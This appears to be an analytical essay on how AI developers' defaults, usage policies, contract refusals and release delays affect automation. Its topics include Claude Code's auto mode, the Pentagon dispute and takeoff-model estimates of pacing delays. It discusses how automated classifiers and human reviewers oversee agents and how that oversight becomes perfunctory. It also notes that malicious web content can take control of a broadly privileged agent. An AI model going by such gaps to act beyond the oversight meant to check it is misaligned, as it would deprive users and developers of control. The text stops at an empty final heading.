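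Anthropic kept a slower default in Claude Code before offering a faster option, auto mode. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the company called its default settings "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that they stopped people from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a separate automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous, and the user gets far fewer requests for approval.

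Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans on August 14. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision with figures on how people used the previous default. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, and 62 percent of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. By June, nearly half of command-line users had written rules broad enough to let Claude Code run almost anything.

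Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and included one plainly dangerous command among the prompts. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less about damaging code that was not their own, but the decline over a session suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive. Simon Willison, a programmer who wants more independent tests of auto mode's security, also writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is clearly not going to produce safe behaviour.

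Anthropic justifies the change on grounds of safety and output. It reports that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans complete about 25 percent more code changes, although these users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway. In the announcement, Anthropic also compares auto mode with the automatic review mode in OpenAI's Codex, but only on how well each resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Codex had that mode by July, so programmers tired of approving prompts could switch to Codex. Competition may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic does not give it as a reason in the announcement.

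The slower default had lasted more than a year, and Anthropic still won business customers. Ramp was already recording that growth in January 2026. But anyone could turn the default off, and a large minority did. If Anthropic had made approval compulsory, many programmers would probably have moved to Codex or Cursor, because each approval prompt slows them down and their tools make it easy to change models.

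The new default could raise automation even if models stop improving. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1 percent of turns) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because the growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. These turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout.

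Some customers have already reorganised their work around auto mode. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves research agents running overnight, and people review the finished changes in the morning. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, and would email administrators at larger customers before changing their default. The change reached different plans at different times, so Anthropic could compare the plans to estimate how much a default alone changes delegation, if it accounted for differences between their users.

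A slower default is more likely to last if the pause helps the user. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual permission requests. A developer could ask for approval once, at the planning stage, and then let the agent work without asking again. People would still decide what the agent builds, and a faster rival would have less of an advantage, because stopping a bad plan early can save more time than the pause takes.

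## Usage policies and requirements for human review

A usage policy is part of the contract and applies to everyone who uses the model, unlike a default setting, which a customer can switch off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use their policies to keep a person involved in some decisions that AI could make alone. None of them forbids customers from replacing workers with AI, and neither does Meta in its rules for the open-weight Llama models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, last revised in November 2026, states that it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry or line of business. A company could dismiss its whole accounts department and give the work to Claude without breaking any of these rules.

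### Decisions that need a person

Anthropic requires human review when Claude's output advises an individual, or recommends a decision about one, in law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits or legal status. Someone with the right training, any licence the law requires and the authority to change the output must "meaningfully review" it before anyone relies on it. The customer must also tell the individual that AI was involved. In policing and criminal justice, Anthropic bans using Claude to recommend decisions about individuals, even if a person reviews the recommendations.

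The employment clause covers hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, performance reviews and dismissal. An employer therefore can't let Claude alone choose which clerk to dismiss. But a decision that the company no longer needs any clerks is probably exempt, because the human review requirement excludes business operations that do not concern a specific individual. Most bookkeeping, programming and marketing is exempt for the same reason.

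The review requirement may preserve little human work even where it applies. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims that each used to take a clerk 40 minutes, or 667 hours in total. Claude approves 700 in full, which Anthropic's policy allows without human review if the law permits it. A qualified person spends 10 minutes on each of the other 300. Human time falls to 50 hours, a drop of more than 92 percent, and the insurer has followed the policy as long as it tells claimants about the AI. In Demirer and colleagues' equation for effective work, the requirement stops φ from growing without limit, so the task is never fully automated, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the review.

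OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas largely match Anthropic's but also include critical infrastructure, national security and the safety components of products. Anyone who builds a tool that gives other people tailored advice that requires a licence must involve a licensed professional. OpenAI does not define what counts as a review, and its policy contains no general requirement to tell people that AI was used in a decision about them.

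The equivalent clause in Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It applies to automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in high-risk areas, and requires only "human supervision". A firm could argue that an employee who watches a dashboard and occasionally intervenes meets this requirement, even if nobody reads the individual decisions.

| Developer | What the policy covers | What a person must do | General duty to disclose AI use to the person affected |
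|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Advice and decisions about individuals in 11 areas | Review the output, with the training and authority to change it | Yes |
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas, and tools that give licensed advice | Review the action, or take part as a licensed professional | No |
| Google | Decisions that harm individual rights in high-risk areas | Supervise | No |
| Meta (Llama) | Professional work that requires a licence | Hold the licence | No |

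The rules for open-weight models require less. Meta's *Use policy* for Llama 3 bars the unlicensed practice of professions such as law and medicine, and unlawful discrimination in employment, credit and housing. The Llama 4 licence, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, has the same clause on professions. An early DeepSeek licence went further in one respect by prohibiting "fully automated decision making" that harms a person's legal rights, according to The Day After AI's *What You Need to Know About DeepSeek AI’s License and Its Restrictions*. But DeepSeek has since moved to permissive terms. The licence summarised in ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* requires only that users keep the copyright and permission notices.

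### Changes since 2025

Anthropic has tightened its rules on decisions about individuals. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. A supplier of hiring software could have argued that the requirements didn't apply because its customers were employers. The current policy instead applies them when the output is advice or a decision about a particular person, and it lists screening and ranking job candidates among the covered uses.

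Anthropic has loosened its rules for publishers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the old and new texts and finds that automatically generated content for publication is no longer a high-risk use. The 2025 version required a news site that published such articles to have a person review them and to disclose the use of AI. The site can now publish them without human review, unless an article gives advice in one of the 11 areas. Of all the changes, this one most directly lets customers remove a human job, and Anthropic made it while its models were improving quickly.

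The new policy also requires that, if Claude controls a vehicle, a factory process or other equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. One operator might watch several machines, so this requirement too may preserve fewer jobs than it first appears. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the company's changes as clarifications of existing rules.

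A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 2025 bars the automation of high-stakes "decisions" without human review, while the current text refers to "actions" and includes transactions and submissions. An agent can file a form or move money without doing anything its user would call a decision, so the new wording covers more of what agents do. The 2025 policy also prohibited providing licensed advice without a professional. That clause now applies specifically to people who build or offer tools for others, so it is clearly not aimed at someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

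The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, notes that OpenAI's 2025 clause on professional advice mirrored a revision Anthropic had announced two months earlier. OpenAI may have imitated Anthropic, but both companies also faced the same laws on professional licensing. OpenAI had published specific rules for high-risk industries as early as February 2023, according to its own list of changes.

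### From the contract to a suspended account

Enforcement begins when a customer accepts the terms. Under Anthropic's policy, a business that builds an agent is responsible for what the agent does, including through browsers and connected software. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests. Classifiers, automated systems that check a model's inputs and outputs, can then block an exchange as it happens. Anthropic tells users that a block does not in itself mean they have broken a rule. Some cybersecurity and life-science customers can apply for looser safeguards.

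The next stage is a review of the account. Google says it enforces its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* with a combination of automated systems and human reviewers. If they confirm a violation, Google notifies the user, and after repeated violations it may restrict the user's access to the product or to their whole Google account. Anthropic can warn a customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or end it. Until November 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed sanctions if the company learned of a violation, but Rijo points out that suspicion is now enough. Google and OpenAI both let users appeal.

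Until 2022, OpenAI required customers to submit their applications for review before launch, according to its list of changes. That year it first let them launch without waiting for approval and then stopped requiring registration. Since then it has relied on automated and manual monitoring. Prior approval gives an AI developer far more control over automation than monitoring does, because the customer has to describe the finished system, including the people in it, but it would be slow and expensive with millions of customers. OpenAI has brought it back only for national security and law enforcement uses and for services that resell direct access to its models.

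Monitoring works best when the violation appears in the text, as in a request to write malware. The developer cannot tell from the text whether a person reviews the model's output. A bank's software may send the same loan application and receive the same recommendation whether a loan officer studies the answer for ten minutes or the software rejects the applicant at once. The developer also cannot see whether the reviewer is qualified or whether the applicant learns that AI was used. Some business customers arrange for the developer not to keep their data, which leaves even less to examine later.

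A reviewer may do little more than approve what the AI proposes, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did when Claude Code showed them a dangerous command. A doctor or loan officer who could lose their licence should be more careful than a paid tester. But their employer can still set a target of 60 cases an hour, which leaves one minute for each, and nothing in the employer's contract with the developer prevents this. Anthropic's use of the word "meaningfully" gives it grounds to act against such a customer if a complaint or news report reveals the practice.

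No developer appears to have published a count of customers who lost access because they left out a required human review. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of conversations broke the company's election rules, based on a sample of 250,000 from one week. That would be about five conversations if the percentage applies to the whole sample. The figure measures violations by users of the consumer app and does not count suspensions. Anthropic also publishes totals of banned accounts, but does not break them down by the clause violated. Google's explanation gives no totals.

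By a rough calculation, these clauses return little work to people. If they cover a tenth of all automated work, review gives back a tenth of the covered work, and half of customers comply, then people do 0.5 percent of the work that AI would otherwise do. A developer with 40 percent of the market would account for 0.2 percent of that work. These numbers are invented, but each would have to be several times higher for the effect to be large.

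Few customers are likely to change supplier over a review clause, because the largest rivals have similar ones and skipping the review is easier than switching. The diverted share may therefore be low and the rate of evasion high. Even if every customer complied, the clause would not be the only reason for the reviews. Hospitals, banks and insurers have their own legal duties and face the risk of lawsuits, so many would keep a reviewer even if Anthropic removed the clause. The clause matters most for small firms and new kinds of software that regulators do not yet cover.

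### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The case of the US Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, is much better documented. The department started using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

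Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events using the later court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

In response, President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by early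 September.

An internal memorandum gave the department's reasons, including Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to alter the model and its safeguards. It also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials wrote that they doubted whether the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off.

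Rivals quickly took the business. xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on February 27, within hours of the president's order. Its contract permitted all lawful purposes but barred the department from letting the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models in its own cloud, with its own safeguards. A few days later, after public criticism, it added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In April, Google reportedly signed a classified contract that covered any lawful government purpose.

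### Two courts, two designations

The government had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, which is why two courts could reach opposite results at the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocks the government's measures while the case proceeds |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the designation under a 2018 procurement law |
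| August 27 | District court in San Francisco | Sets aside the designation under an older, narrower law |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected, but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

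The two judges in that majority also read the 2018 law broadly. It covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and they held that this requires no bad motive. In their view, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at an honest contractor enforcing known restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

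On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands for now and, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, prevents defence contractors from using Claude on their defence contracts but not elsewhere.

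### What the refusal changed

The department lost little of its general AI capability through Anthropic's refusal. At least two other developers had agreed to supply it by the end of February, so for ordinary military uses, such as summarising intelligence, the diverted share was probably close to 1 in the long run. Replacing Claude took longer than signing a contract. US forces reportedly still used it in strikes on Iran just after the ban, and officials gave themselves up to six months to remove it. Anthropic could not withhold only the two disputed uses, because the department would not buy the rest on those terms.

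No public evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal has prevented or delayed mass surveillance of Americans or the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in either. If that is true, Anthropic had no current use to block, and the dispute was about who would decide on future uses. If the Pentagon does want such uses later, xAI's broad terms may permit those that are lawful.

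The effect of Anthropic's stand on rivals' terms is easier to see, though still hard to measure. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic had rejected, but strengthened its protections against surveillance after the dispute drew attention to them. OpenAI's current policy requires approval for national security work and human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. OpenAI describes these as existing principles that it has now added to the policy, and Altman had told staff before the deal that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits. Anthropic's stand therefore probably affected the wording and timing of OpenAI's rules more than their general direction. A restriction that only repeats the law adds little if the government reinterprets the law.

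The dispute had its largest visible effect on public debate. Contract terms that few people outside the industry had read became the subject of two federal cases. A group of Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful operations. This objection has some force even for people who share Anthropic's two limits, because a supplier with different values could use the same power to impose limits they would dislike.

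Anthropic's overall sales did not visibly suffer, although its executives had warned the court in March that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The D.C. Circuit judges who declined to suspend the designation in April called the harm "relatively contained". By then Anthropic had announced annualised revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $14 billion in February. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid the company kept rising through October. Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store in the days after the refusal.

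Some customers may have chosen Claude because of the publicity, but the growth began before the dispute, and demand for coding agents explains much of it. Sales might have grown faster without the designation. The figures show that a developer can lose a powerful customer over a principle and still prosper, at least when its product is in high demand and a court blocks the harshest sanctions. The contract's ceiling of $200 million was about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February.

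### One military buyer and millions of businesses

A developer that refused to automate office work would turn away its main source of income rather than a small part of it. Engineering and customer service account for most of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and both involve work that AI now partly automates. Rivals would gain the revenue and could spend it on better models.

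Usage policies are also harder to enforce when a developer has many customers. Hegseth and Amodei directly discussed one buyer's intentions, yet Anthropic still seems to have learned about at least one operation through a contractor. With millions of businesses, a developer would have to infer from fragments of text whether a customer was helping its staff or replacing them, even though a request such as "Summarise these 500 complaints" would be the same in both cases. The customer could also describe the work however it liked.

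Substitutes are also easier to find in ordinary business. Only a few developers can supply classified military systems, yet the Pentagon had an agreement with another one within a day of losing patience with Anthropic. An office that wants to process invoices can choose among many closed models or run open-weight ones on its own computers. The diverted share for a ban on routine office automation should therefore be at least as high as for general military use, once firms have had time to adapt their software.

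Businesses, unlike the Pentagon, cannot designate a supplier a security risk or order other companies to stop dealing with it, so a developer that refuses them risks little beyond lost sales. But they may share the Pentagon's worry about control. A bank that builds its operations around Claude depends on a supplier that can change the model or the rules. If that supplier banned some kinds of automation, the bank would have a reason to keep a second supplier ready, even if the ban did not affect its own work.

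The public response may also differ. Most people can see why a company would refuse to help build autonomous weapons or watch citizens, and rivals had to explain their own positions within days. A refusal to automate payroll would divide opinion because it would protect some workers but raise costs for their employers and customers. OpenAI's quick amendment is therefore weak evidence that rivals would copy limits on office automation.

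## Withholding products and delaying models

A developer that cannot tell how customers use a model can still decide not to sell it, or to build it later. How long either decision matters depends on the time to match, which is the interval between one firm having a capability or product and a rival offering an equivalent. If a rival needs three months, customers who want to automate a task with such a model wait at most three months.

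In the six cases below, the time to match runs from the first announcement or release. The developer usually had the capability somewhat earlier.

| Capability | Announced or released | First close equivalent | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 14, 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 22, 2019 | 6 months |
| DALL-E 2 | April 6, 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 22, 2022 | 4½ months |
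| Claude's computer use | October 22, 2024 | OpenAI's Operator, January 23, 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Code | February 24, 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI, April 16, 2025 | 7 weeks |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Claude's desktop agent with phone control, March 2026 | about 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | 16 days |

### GPT-2 and DALL-E 2

GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. In February 2019 it published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI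 released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper, so copying it took money and skill but no new idea. A developer that announces a model and then withholds it also shows rivals that such a model can be built. Withholding a model would probably delay rivals for longer if the developer kept the model secret, but then no other firm could follow its example.

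OpenAI at first used a waiting list to limit access to DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and restricted what people could draw with it. Midjourney, another image generator, opened to the public in July 2022. In August, the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a good home computer, and users soon learned to switch off its filter. OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks later. It may have planned to do so anyway, but by then the list kept hardly anyone from generating images. OpenAI's caution gave illustrators a few months at most before cheap AI images arrived, and some of the new tools had fewer restrictions than DALL-E 2.

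### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. About fifty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs.

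Anthropic restricted the model because it worried about what attackers could do with it, not because it refused to automate jobs. The organisations that had access were free to save labour with it. The restriction also affected automation, because for nine weeks other businesses could not use Anthropic's strongest model for ordinary programming or office work. On June 9, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

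OpenAI took even less time, releasing GPT-5.5 in late April. The British government's AI Security Institute found that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests. OpenAI had its own filters against hacking requests, so the ability was still not freely available, but customers could buy a comparable model for other work. The research group Epoch AI later judged that Mythos had been about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. A model can be that far ahead of the trend but only slightly ahead of its closest competitor if several developers improve sharply at about the same time.

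Delaying a model by a few weeks helps security more than employment. Companies can use the delay to repair flaws, and those repairs still protect them after attackers get a similar model. A clerk who keeps a job for nine more weeks has no protection afterward unless the clerk or the employer has used the time to prepare.

### Agents from the large developers and from one programmer

Anthropic was also the first large developer to sell a computer-using agent, a model that reads screenshots, moves the cursor and types. It released the agent to software developers in October 2024. Google showed a similar prototype to selected testers in December, and OpenAI released Operator to its highest-paying American subscribers in January 2025. The model behind Operator completed 38 percent of OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, compared with 15 percent for Claude at the October release. ByteDance,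 the Chinese owner of TikTok, published a similar open-weight model, also in January.

If Anthropic had refused to launch, computer-using agents would have reached the market at most three months later. Automation would have been set back by even less, because the first version failed at most of the tasks people gave it. Businesses that wanted to build such an agent into their own software would have waited somewhat longer, because OpenAI did not offer them its model until March 2025 and Google did not offer its own until October.

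Programming agents spread faster. Seven weeks after Claude Code came out, OpenAI released Codex CLI, an agent that also runs in a programmer's command window. Google released Gemini CLI four months after Claude Code.

These cases show how quickly rivals matched products that a developer launched, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when a developer withholds one. Rivals could see that programmers liked Claude Code and would pay for it. If Anthropic had never released it, OpenAI might have taken longer to see the demand, although it already had models that could write code and strong reasons to sell them. The table also includes only capabilities that a rival matched, but it is hard to name a widely used AI product that had no close substitute within a year.

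OpenClaw shows that the large developers are not the only ones who decide which agents exist. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can read files, send email and use a browser. Security specialists warned against giving a model such wide access, because a malicious web page or message could take control of it. It still became popular in late January 2026, when hundreds of thousands of people noticed it. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and by March Anthropic was letting customers direct Claude's work on their desktop computers from a phone.

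OpenClaw had no model of its own, so users connected it to Claude, OpenAI's models or an open-weight model. A developer that declines to build an agent because it would automate too much therefore does little to limit automation unless it also stops outsiders from building one with its model. The developer's usage policy could forbid this but would be hard to enforce, and OpenClaw's users could have switched to another model by changing a setting.

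### The lag of open-weight models

A rival developer may later restrict its own closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers that already run it. Even if all the closed developers refused to offer a capability, their refusal could therefore delay automation at most until open-weight models caught up.

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, this is a reasonable guide to how far open-weight models currently lag, though it gives an upper range rather than an average. Epoch AI's earlier estimates, based on benchmark scores, put the average lag at about three months for open-weight models in late 2025 and seven months for Chinese models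 since 2023. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that the gap has started to widen because American developers have made it harder to train on their models' outputs, but gives no measurement.

The lag that matters to a business depends on the task. A model that sorts invoices only has to be good enough at sorting invoices, and open-weight models reached that standard for many routine tasks some time ago, so the lag for those tasks is already zero. A lag of six months or more matters most for long agentic tasks, where a slightly weaker model fails much more often because it has to get many steps right in a row.

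### A delay moves the adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. A common formula for the share of work that AI does in month t is

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − t₀))),

where K is the final share, r sets the speed of adoption and t₀ is the month in which adoption is halfway there. If every supplier delays the technology by L months and nothing else changes, t₀ becomes t₀ + L. The curve moves to the right, and K stays where it was.

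Suppose that AI will eventually do 40 percent of the work in an occupation, and that its share takes four years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths of that level. A three-month delay lowers the automated share in any given month by at most about 2.7 percentage points, and the difference then shrinks towards zero. Over the whole period, the extra work people do equals the final automated share multiplied by the length of the delay. Here that is 40 percent of three months, or 1.2 months of the occupation's total work.

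That is the effect if everyone waits. If only one developer delays, its customers can move the diverted share of the work to rivals at once, and the rivals' existing customers don't wait.

A delay can change the final share of work that is automated if people use the time to make lasting changes. Suppose that during those three months a professional body requires a person to sign off certain reports, and that this lowers the final share from 40 to 38 percent. Once adoption has levelled off, the 2-point difference preserves as much human work in five years as the delay did. The delay could also raise the final share. A company might use the time to tidy its records and redesign jobs around the coming product, and then automate work it would otherwise have left alone.

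Developers and the firms that use their models may make up part of a delay after it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a limit on the computing power used to train models. Progress is faster after the limit than it would have been without it only if the limit ends or fails suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. How quickly adoption catches up similarly depends on how prepared firms are. A firm that has everything ready except the model can go through the early part of the adoption curve in weeks, but one that needs two years to retrain its staff and starts only when the product arrives will still be behind long after the release.

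### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Holding back a finished product affects customers directly, while slowing research affects what developers can sell later. Anthropic announced both at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers should slow down enough to get through the present period safely.

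Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei, the company's CEO, said no security incident prompted the delay. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

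The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before it uses that model in research to make future models more capable. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

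Unlike the first two measures, a third takes something away from customers now. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up. Customers keep the models they have, so the pause only postpones whatever extra automation a better model would bring. The extra automation can be noticeable, as Demirer and colleagues found for programmers when Opus 4.5 arrived. But a programmer who wants the next improvement can also get it from OpenAI or Google.

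### What the AI Futures Project's model measures

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much delay these measures cause. Its model simulates a takeoff, the period when AI does a growing share of AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

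| Wait before using a new model in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A wait has a limited effect because the lab keeps working in the meantime. As Gould and Bostock explain, it carries on with the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simplified calculation shows how much time it loses. Let w be the wait and let R be the speed of research with the new model divided by the speed with the old one. During the wait the lab does w days of work at the old speed and misses w·(R − 1) days' worth. Once it can use the new model, making that up takes

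w·(1 − 1/R) days.

If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by a little over two days. If it doubles the speed, the wait sets research back by seven days. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A single new model presumably adds less than that, so each wait would now set Anthropic back by less than a week. The lost time grows later in the takeoff, when each new model helps more, and it adds up over several models.

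Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the most time the wait could gain in one scenario. If six generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the point of no return, and research stops completely during each 14-day wait, the total gain is 84 days. If research continues and each model doubles the speed of research, six waits would gain 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 37.

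The six-week delay in pretraining has an even smaller effect because Anthropic has not stopped its research and development, as Lifland notes. Its researchers can presumably start the later training run with better methods than they would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The model may also leave out the effect of moving people from research to security work.

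Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The two assessments concern different delays. Anthropic's next model may come out several weeks late, which matters for sales and for waiting customers, even if the pause delays dangerous AI in general by only days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the pause is real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and have had plenty to do with them before starting again. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

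The four weeks in the table refer to the date when AI can do nearly all white-collar work, and firms would still need time to adopt it. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The figures for 14 days are based on a wait that lasts throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment with models that advance the frontier.

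### One lab or all of them?

The model's results depend on which developer waits. The example Lifland links to has one entry for an American "Leading lab" and another for China, so the estimates seem to describe how much a leading developer slows itself down, not how much the whole industry would slow if Anthropic waited and OpenAI did not.

If the leading developer slows down and the next developer carries on as before, the capability is delayed by the length of the slowdown or the leader's head start, whichever is shorter. For example, if Anthropic leads by eight weeks, a four-week slowdown postpones the capability by the full four weeks, because Anthropic still gets there first. A five-month slowdown would postpone it by only eight weeks, because the rival would get there by then. If Anthropic isn't in the lead, slowing down doesn't change when the capability first arrives.

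A short delay by the leader can therefore have almost its full effect, but most of a long delay has none. The bound would be too low if rivals learn from the leader's work and slow down when it does. Amodei acknowledges this influence when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The bound would be too high for automation, which also depends on how many customers a developer can serve and how soon those customers reorganise.

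Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a different rule in June. The lab with the top-ranked model would not use that model for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that this would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing, but it would do so only until another lab used the model to build a better one. That lab would then face the same restriction, and the others could continue. The rule would reduce the leader's advantage more reliably than it would slow progress. Howard proposed it to show that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit its warnings, and did not want a slowdown himself.

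### Should one company stop alone?

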